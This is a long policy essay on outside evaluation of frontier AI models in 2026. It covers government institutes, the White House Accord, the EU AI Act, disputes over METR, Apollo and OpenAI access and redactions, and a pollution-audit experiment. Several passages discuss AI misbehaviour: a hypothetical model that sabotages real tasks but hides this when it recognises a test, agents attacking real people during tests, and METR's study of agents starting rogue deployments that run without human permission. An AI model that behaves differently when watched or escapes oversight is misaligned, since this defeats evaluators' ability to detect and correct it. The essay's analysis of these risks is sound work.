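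These errors are a good reason to doubt the exact rates and to demand safer tests, but not to leave testing to the developers, who had similar incidents. The institute stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, published its mistakes and said it would ask METR to review them. Its report embarrassed the testers, so it is unlikely that the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' models, a possibility some commentators raised, according to Out-Law. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring.

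### When a model recognises the test

AISI could not establish when the agents knew they were dealing with real people, or how far they believed they were in a fictional scenario. This uncertainty lets developers challenge the evaluation method on grounds that carmakers could not have used against a crash test. A car can detect a test only if someone installs software for that purpose, as Volkswagen did. An AI model may infer that it is being tested from an oddly neat task or a company that doesn't exist, even if nobody intended it to.

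Suppose the fictional developer Norland has a model that sabotages 10% of tasks when it believes the work is real, and none when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, the evaluator will see sabotage in only 2% of all tests. Running more tests of the same kind will make that estimate more precise but won't bring it closer to the true rate of 10%.

Models can tell tests from real use to some extent. In 2025 Needham and colleagues asked several models to distinguish test transcripts from real ones. On a scale where guessing earns 0.5 and a perfect score is 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Recognising a test can also change a model's behaviour. Anthropic reported that year that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in about 13% of the conversations in one set of automated tests. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising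 tests, the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

A model that suspects it is being tested may hide a dangerous skill or behave better than it would in real use. It may also behave worse, if it mistakes real people for characters in a game. A developer could therefore dismiss an alarming result, and a critic a reassuring one, by arguing that the model suspected a test, but neither can consistently accept that argument only when it helps them. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagree over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

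The challenge weakens claims about how a model will usually behave much more than claims about what it can do. A model that breaks into a network during a test has the skill to do so, whatever it believed at the time. An agent that attacks a real maintainer because it thinks he is fictional could make the same mistake after release. For claims about ordinary behaviour, evaluators need records of what models do in actual use, which only the developer can provide.

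### CAISI's change of mission

Like the British institute, the American one began by cooperating with developers. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. That autumn both companies, with Google and dozens of other organisations, asked Congress to make the institute permanent by law. Congress had not done so when President Trump took office in January 2025.

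The threat to the institute therefore came from the government. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Its new mission was to be the industry's main government contact and to focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Britain had dropped "safety" from its own institute's name that February but kept the institute's budget and staff largely intact.

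Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that industry sources told the New York Times CAISI had been "sidelined". In the same week of May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those with OpenAI and Anthropic. Hatheway argues that its tests may be rigorous but are not independent of industry. Voluntary agreements alone don't prove bias, since AISI relies on them too. The bigger problem is that CAISI has to both serve as the companies' contact and judge their models. It depends on their goodwill for the first job, which gives it a reason to be lenient in the second.

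### A classified test

In June 2026 the president gave the most important decisions to a different agency, the National Security Agency (NSA). *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order, lets the NSA's director decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Officials set the threshold with a classified test. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order lists officials whom the director should consult about each decision, but it omits the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent.

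The order rules out any mandatory licence or approval for new models. A developer that disagrees with the NSA can therefore withdraw, but would probably have trouble suing, because the designation by itself imposes no duty. Thirty days would be enough for AISI's standard tests, and perhaps for its deepest ones if nothing went wrong.

When the administration was about to present the finished framework to industry in August, an official would not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). In September, 28 organisations from across the political spectrum objected in the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They accepted that the government might have to keep some parts secret, but wanted it to publish the standards, requirements and structure. They also warned that rules known only to the largest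 companies would disadvantage smaller developers.

Secrecy is reasonable here because a published hacking test could teach attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that government-funded research centres, which take no money from developers, assess the models first. The government could accept both this proposal and the coalition's demand with little risk to security, because it could still keep the test questions secret.

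### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which later announcements list under SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

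1. Controls inside the company monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

The two-page accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies later agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026. They have until January 31, 2027 to put minimum internal standards for technical controls in place, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

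Each auditor may therefore start work before the company has settled the standards the auditor will check. The company will also write those standards and choose the auditor, as Boeing chose the engineers who certified its aircraft. This is still more outside scrutiny than some of the six companies had before, and auditors can report concerns to the board committee rather than only to the managers responsible. But if an auditor finds that the controls don't work, the accord gives nobody outside the company the power to act on that finding.

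The companies' support for outside testing has drawn suspicion. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic called for independent tests before release that September, as both companies prepared to sell shares to the public. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the leading companies were using safety to build "a wall or a moat" against smaller rivals, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026). Philip Morris's rivals made the same complaint about the 2009 tobacco law. Rolfes may be right about the motive, but who has to obey a rule matters more than who asked for it, because a rule that applies only to the most powerful models would place little burden on small developers.

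### Whether governments have the capacity

Developers can argue that even a willing government lacks the people and computers to evaluate the best models. Hatheway, who wants more independent testing, gives figures that support this argument: private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. AISI's experience also suggests that keeping up is hard. A model first completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network in April 2026, and by December two models had completed the hardest simulation it had built.

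But an evaluator needs much less than a developer does, because it only has to check particular claims. AISI has shown that a government team can do this when a company switches off the safeguards and the government pays for specialists. CAISI's weakness is partly a political choice, since Congress and the administration decide how many people it employs. OpenAI's own proposals have assumed that federal experts can help. In March 2025 it proposed to the White House a voluntary partnership in which companies would work with the government on national security risks and get relief from state laws in return.

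The capacity argument is more convincing as a warning against giving a weak evaluator the final say. If every model needed a small team's approval, the team could delay harmless models and miss dangerous ones, and its approval would give the public false confidence. That is a reason to hire more testers before making their verdicts binding.

### The EU's power to evaluate

The EU AI Act's rules for new general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It does this through the AI Office, which first asks the developer for documents. If the documents don't show whether the developer is obeying the Act, or if the office wants to investigate a risk to the public at large, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means,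 including source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer could challenge the office's jurisdiction on several grounds. It could argue that its documents were sufficient and the office had no need to test. The Act exempts models built solely for scientific research, and a developer might claim that exemption for a powerful model it uses only internally. Models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU's courts can review these questions and can cancel or change a fine. The power was only four months old in early December 2026, and court cases take far longer, so nobody can yet be sure how broadly judges will read it.

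A code of practice sets out how developers can show that they comply. The experts appointed by the Commission to write it changed its requirement for outside evaluation over successive drafts. The first draft, in November 2024, called for independent assessment "as appropriate". The third, in March 2025, required companies to get an outside assessment before release, with exceptions. The final version, in July 2025, kept that requirement for models with the most serious risks but excused developers in two cases. A developer is exempt if its model is about as safe as another that has already gone through the process, or if it looked early for a qualified evaluator, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to find one.

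The second exception is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but a company could set terms so restrictive that no evaluator would accept them. The code still requires the company to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused in July 2025, when its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". His objection had some merit on outside evaluation, because the Act requires developers of the riskiest models to evaluate them but does not require outside evaluators. Signing was voluntary, but Meta must still obey the Act. Its refusal mainly means that it must prove compliance another way and may face more questions from the AI Office than signatories do.

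### State audits and federal pre-emption

American states have tried several times to require what the accord now asks companies to do voluntarily. California's SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and publish a redacted report. OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024, arguing for "a federally-driven set of AI policies, rather than a patchwork of state laws". Anthropic had criticised an earlier version for enforcing rules before any harm occurred, but concluded after amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered models according to their size and cost, and might give people a false sense of security about smaller ones.

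It was also reasonable to object to the audits themselves, because AISI had doubts at the time about certifying any model as safe. An auditor could still have checked whether a company was following its own safety plan, which is easier to establish and is what SB 1047 mostly required.

Later laws dropped the audits. An early version of California's SB 53 would have required them from 2030, but the law Newsom signed in September 2025 requires large developers only to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and disclose how involved outside evaluators were. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. New York's RAISE Act also lost an audit requirement in the legislature, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after changes that brought it closer to California's law. Another California bill, SB 813, would have relied on licensed private verifiers.

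Opponents of these laws also targeted the legislators who sponsored them. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, chose the RAISE Act's sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target when he ran for Congress. It argued that differing state rules would slow American companies and help China. California's and New York's laws are similar enough that a developer could probably meet most requirements of both with one set of documents, though developers would have good reason to object if they had to satisfy 50 incompatible audits.

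Pre-emption would remove the state rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In an executive order that December, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to draft a federal replacement. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the plan depends on judges or Congress. The White House (2026) proposed a national framework to Congress, but it had not become law by July 2026.

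A single national standard would meet OpenAI's objection to a patchwork of state laws, and if it included compulsory testing, it could protect people in every state. But if Congress overrode the state laws and left federal testing voluntary, developers would escape the state rules without having to accept any federal evaluator's authority. Congress would also be legislating without a public account of how the federal tests work, which is one reason the 28 organisations gave for publishing the framework.

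## AI developers and private evaluators

No statute gives a private evaluator authority, so what it may see and publish depends on what the developer agrees to. METR did its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under non-disclosure agreements that gave it no right to share its findings with outsiders, and it asked people not to call that work an audit. By 2026, METR and its peers could publish much more, and their disputes with developers that year were mostly about what the new limits were.

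### METR's bargain in May

In February and March 2026, METR studied how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and see the model's raw reasoning, and told METR how it monitored its agents. METR wanted to know whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded in May that they could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very hard to stop.

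The companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR called this a meaningful improvement on some of its earlier agreements. But a company could still leave at any point before it had approved the use of its information, and METR would not tell anyone that the company had left. Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

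The silent exit is the most worrying of these terms. If the fictional developer Norland had joined the study, done badly and left, the public would have read a report on its competitors without learning that Norland had taken part. Readers of the May report cannot know whether a fifth company did this. METR offered the option because it needed the companies' goodwill for a process nobody had tried before, and without it there might have been no report.

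METR also disclosed that it had contested few redactions, had tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Leaving out claims one cannot defend is good practice, but METR did not say whether it held flattering claims to the same standard.

Despite this caution, METR has criticised a company by name. On May 8 METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was too small and too loosely worded to show much. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It accepted Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic was going to revise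 its report in response, so METR published its original review alongside an updated one and explained the differences. Readers could therefore still see what Anthropic had originally got wrong.

### A veto that Anthropic did not use

METR's next public review of Anthropic came out on October 20. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that its models were unlikely to do catastrophic harm by pursuing aims of their own. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

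The reviewers agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing this criticism to appear.

But one unused veto is weak evidence that vetoes are harmless. The public may never hear of a review that a company suppresses, so no one can tell from published reviews how often companies use the power. Reviewers who know about a veto may also soften a draft before the company sees it. And even a review without redactions can omit evidence that readers need. Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its own report, and those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers learned METR's opinion but could not see the examples.

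### Anthropic's October terms

In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that they should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the private negotiations, reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared the findings could reveal trade secrets. Reuters also reported that the talks had changed quickly, so an early demand from a company's lawyers may not have been included in the contract.

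Two days later, on October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The Japanese news editor 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team's six members could use almost the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also gave them company hardware and a place to work, and could not veto the publication of their risk analysis.

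Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company would still keep some safety information private, either because it could help malicious users or because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. Anthropic would show this material to evaluators, who would then tell the public what they conclude from it. The company also named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and said that an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially.

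Under the redaction terms that METR described three weeks later, Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and say whether any of its findings depended significantly on the missing material. Readers could then put less trust in conclusions that rested on hidden evidence, and would have less reason to be suspicious of redactions that did not affect the findings.

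### What Anthropic redacted in November

The first big test of these terms was a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Faster research could leave less time to check whether each new model is safe. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company between August and October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time workers. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

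METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on METR's main measure, an index that combines many tests, were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but stressed that it was very unsure.

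Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

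Anthropic therefore redacted far more in November than in October, when it had a veto. The difference probably comes from what METR had seen. The October review relied on a report that Anthropic had already written, while the November team had spent weeks with raw internal data. Employee-like access can make an evaluator's conclusions more reliable because it provides better evidence, but that evidence is also more likely to be secret, which can make the conclusions harder for anyone else to check.

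The hidden evidence mattered more because much of it, according to METR, had several plausible interpretations. An honest summary would be nearly as good as the original if a document plainly showed, for example, that research had doubled in speed. But if experts could reasonably interpret the evidence differently, outsiders would learn from a summary only which interpretation METR preferred.

There is little sign that Anthropic used its redactions to hide embarrassing findings, since it let METR publish details from the private report along with criticism of its public statement. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled the pace of that research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic sounded less certain in the unpublished text. It put its best estimate just below two and suspected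 that this was too high, but also thought it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private report that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

Anthropic also let METR publish a disagreement about Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed, so it did not concede METR's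 point about the July models.

### Secrets that are also evidence

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This argument is partly commercial and partly about safety. If faster AI research is dangerous, publishing information that speeds it up is dangerous too, so someone with no stake in Anthropic might well want those details kept private.

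The study examined the speed of research. Details of how Anthropic uses AI to build better models would help a competitor, but they are also the best evidence of how fast the company is moving. No definition of "confidential" will remove this overlap between secrets and evidence of risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic about the redactions in late November. In a letter of December 4, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information. White (2026) wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, which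 the letter called "a trade-off" that Anthropic continues to assess. The letter is frank, but it explains only why the material should not become public, not why committee members could not read it in private.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had already argued for publishing the evidence itself. She thinks nobody yet knows how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, so auditors have no settled standard for passing or failing a company. Outsiders have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, she argued, but they should not also have to trust its judgment on hard scientific questions. Published evidence would let them tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

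Cotra also answers the fear of helping rivals. Companies find it legally and socially difficult to share safety methods privately, so they learn about each other's methods mostly from what is public. A redaction that keeps a research technique from a competitor may also keep a safety technique from it. This is a good reason to publish how a company monitors its agents, for example, but little reason to publish how it trains models faster. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable.

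### The risks of letting evaluators in

Developers also have reason to be cautious because METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which compete with one another. An evaluator who has seen how one of them trains its models might unintentionally reveal something to another, perhaps just by asking an unusually well-informed question. METR (2026) warns its staff that even confirming they do not have access to something can reveal information, and that a meeting-room display may show the name of a confidential meeting. METR also gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers evaluating a model see its outputs.

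Reuters reported two further safeguards under discussion. The first would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This is reasonable for individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would make evaluators harder to find, because so few organisations are qualified. METR, for example, is now embedded at both Anthropic and OpenAI. The second would have company employees observe the evaluators as they work. That might prevent leaks, but an engineer with doubts about a model would presumably tell the evaluators less with a colleague watching.

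Evaluators can also be hacked. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them run up a large bill on METR's account for public models. In May others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by accident. METR (2026) believes the attackers got no sensitive information either time, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. A developer could fairly say that its secrets are only as safe as the least secure organisation that holds them. Having evaluators work on the company's premises and hardware, as Anthropic does, largely meets this concern, but it makes them depend on the company for the machines they use to investigate it.

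A developer may also fear how others will use a finding. METR said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration at Anthropic were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old rate, but a headline would probably report only "twice as fast". A company that opens its records may look worse than a rival that reveals nothing. METR's confidentiality rules partly address this by barring staff from making sweeping comparisons between companies, except in official communications. Staff may say that one model scored higher than another, for instance, but not that a company "has nothing that comes close". Such rules make it easier for developers to cooperate, but they also keep some of the best-informed outsiders from telling the public which company worries them most.

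These concerns justify codenames, secure offices and short delays before publication, but not a veto, because a company can protect a secret by redacting it from the report.

### OpenAI's pledge and its pilot

Access caused more trouble at OpenAI. According to Mowshowitz, Sam Altman made his promise of employee-like access on September 12, in response to Anthropic's pledge to do the same. OpenAI announced its first agreements on November 16 and presented them as a way of keeping its commitments under the White House Accord, which asked for much less than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz noticed that the announcement did not mention Altman's promise.

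Under the agreements, Transluce got six weeks on site to examine OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, which test for problems such as deception and manipulation. Apollo got four months for a team of six, with what it called "scoped rules of access".

An employee who finds something odd can open another file or ask a colleague about it. An evaluator with scoped access may have to ask for permission first, which takes time and reveals to the company where the evaluator is looking. But no large company lets every employee read everything, and a narrow pilot is a sensible start when there are no agreed standards for such work. OpenAI could easily have defended the pilot on those grounds if Altman had promised less.

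OpenAI set out common protocols for the pilot, and they deal with most of the matters that the two sides could fight over:

- **Scope.** The protocols allow for changes to the scope as work proceeds, but Transluce, for one, needs OpenAI's consent to widen its own.
- **Workplace.** Evaluators work in a secure environment on OpenAI's site.
- **Staff.** There are rules for discussions with employees, along with an attestation, or formal statement.
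- **Conflicts of interest.** Evaluators disclose conflicts, and there are cooling-off periods, which put some time between a person's work for one organisation and a conflicting job at another.
- **Publication.** OpenAI can ask for redactions and delays, but under Apollo's terms it cannot remove a finding just for being unfavourable.
- **Disputes.** The protocols include a procedure for oversight and for resolving disagreements.

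The publication terms are fairly strong, but the terms on scope are weaker because OpenAI makes the final decision. Even if a company can't remove unfavourable findings, it can still prevent them by limiting what an evaluator examines.

### Apollo's complaint

Apollo's agreement came under strain in less than three weeks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had described four questions about whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the methods for controlling them or their successors. Apollo would examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens in OpenAI's internal use, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect it.

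Apollo complained in early December that OpenAI had since reduced this to "one part of one model's training", a description that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, disputed. If Apollo is right, it could answer part of the first question for a single model and would learn little about the other three. In particular, it could not study internal use, which was its main argument for embedding evaluators.

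Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without seeing the agreement and the messages that followed it. The two sides may have understood "scoped" differently. But Apollo's published list of questions supports its complaint, because it is hard to see how a team could study training, testing and internal use with access to only part of one training process. OpenAI could easily answer the complaint by publishing the scope it thinks it agreed to.

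The public knows about the dispute because Apollo had insisted on "meta-transparency", the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo called this an essential part of the pilot. Under the terms METR accepted in its May study, a company could have withdrawn without anyone outside hearing of it. Restricting Apollo's access now brings OpenAI bad publicity, but Apollo still cannot make OpenAI restore it.

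### Three dismissals

An evaluator also learns from employees, who know which documents to ask for and which official answers are incomplete. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing information with an outside evaluator. The researchers denied the allegation. TechCrunch and CNBC covered the dispute.

A company is entitled to discipline employees who give away secrets, even if the recipient means well. An evaluator is also a poor judge of which secrets would help a rival. But the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, whether or not OpenAI was right about these three. Some of the Boeing engineers who certified the company's aircraft for the government had similar fears about speaking up.

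Clear rules, set in advance, about what employees may tell an evaluator would protect both sides. Honest employees could speak without fear, and the company could prove its case against anyone who broke the rules. OpenAI's November protocols at least address such conversations, but they will help only if employees can raise a concern without first asking a manager whether it counts as confidential.

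### METR's friends and funders

Critics have also questioned whether METR is impartial. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives thought existing evaluators were too close to the leading companies. Critics had also singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors have funded much of the research on AI safety.

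These two complaints imply opposite biases. An evaluator committed to the idea that AI could destroy humanity might exaggerate the danger, while one whose friends work at Anthropic might play it down. Both biases could exist at METR, in different people or in the same person at different times. But a critic who makes both complaints should say whether a particular finding overstates or understates the danger.

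Curi gave two examples of personal ties. The first was that one of the lead outside investigators of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. The second was that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. Companies and safety officials answered that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a leading developer are well suited to evaluating its models.

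Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes the harshest case against METR. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also points out that METR told the press it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and that the free model use METR accepts from companies is worth millions of dollars.

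Gyges then traces METR's funding further back, to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work that gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Coefficient helped fund a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects Coefficient always meant the money for METR but admits there is no proof.

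METR relies on donations, but it refuses money from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the EU AI Office. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. With that many donors, METR could probably survive losing any money connected to Anthropic. However, its published rule covers employees of AI companies and does not mention people who have invested in them.

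METR is stricter about donations than some other evaluators. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of Transluce's 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as donations without conditions. Transluce deserves credit for publishing the figures, but a critic could reasonably ask how freely it would report findings that might upset donors who provide more than a third of its income.

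METR's record gives some evidence against the charge of leniency. Its staff found new weaknesses in the internal monitoring systems of both Anthropic and OpenAI, and in its reviews METR twice told Anthropic that the company's evidence was inadequate. A sceptic could reply that both times METR criticised the reasoning but still endorsed the conclusion that risk was low. The November review is harder to explain this way, because METR thought Anthropic might have crossed its own threshold without acknowledging it.

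Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks. Gyges's most convincing argument is that Anthropic can expel METR, which a bank cannot do to its supervisor. The same would apply to an evaluator with no friends in the industry. METR came close to conceding Gyges's point in May, when it wrote that its work relied on strong relationships with companies and that this had affected its judgment calls.

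### Recent jobs and future ones

METR tests for conflicts of interest by asking whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would have "materially less trust in the assessment". In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes this test and doubts that METR and similar organisations pass it. He asks readers to imagine that the AI developers were BP and Shell, and that charities funded by oil investors had set up the evaluators. Most people would probably trust those evaluators less, at least until they saw some of their work.

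His second article examines AEF-1, a standard that the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, wrote for its field. The standard covers jobs that anyone on an evaluation holds at the company or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but not a job that ended a month earlier or one that might start a month later. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, asks its authors about competing interests from the previous four years.

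*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes two cases in which this gap mattered. One of the people who assessed Anthropic in the autumn was discussing a job with the company, while METR's checklist recorded that nobody worked for both METR and Anthropic. That answer was accurate, and METR did not hide the talks, since its own disclosures are Bak-Coleman's source for them. In the second case, a researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on the May report, which covered OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention his former job.

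An evaluator who used to work at OpenAI is easier to defend than one who hopes to work at Anthropic. The former employee knows where to look, and disclosure lets readers allow for any lingering loyalty or resentment, whereas the hopeful applicant has a reason to please Anthropic now. METR could have avoided the objection by taking that person off the assessment, but its team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people, so losing even one would have reduced the work it could do.

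## Who appoints, pays and gives access to the evaluator

Rules on disclosure and job moves can limit the bias of individual evaluators, but the organisation they work for may still depend on the developer for its appointment, fee or access. The strongest evidence on the effects of removing that dependence comes from pollution audits in western India.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants likely to pollute. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state's Pollution Control Board. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. Even so, by 2009 the board, the plants and the auditors all agreed that the audits were unreliable.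 Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then about $480) for audits that typically cost around 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different arrangement at 473 plants. They picked about half of the plants at random and changed four things there:

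1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the pool paid more to auditors whose readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

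The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the engineers made surprise visits to a sample of these plants too. The auditors had reported that 7% of the plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust in smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a false figure would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

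The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more violations at the plants where the pool paid them, so better auditors can't explain the drop. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the reduction at 28% in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and limiting their influence lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

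The dirtiest plants cut pollution the most, probably because they had the most to fear from an honest report. The board saved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, and in the year before the study it had disconnected the water or electricity of about one plant in ten.

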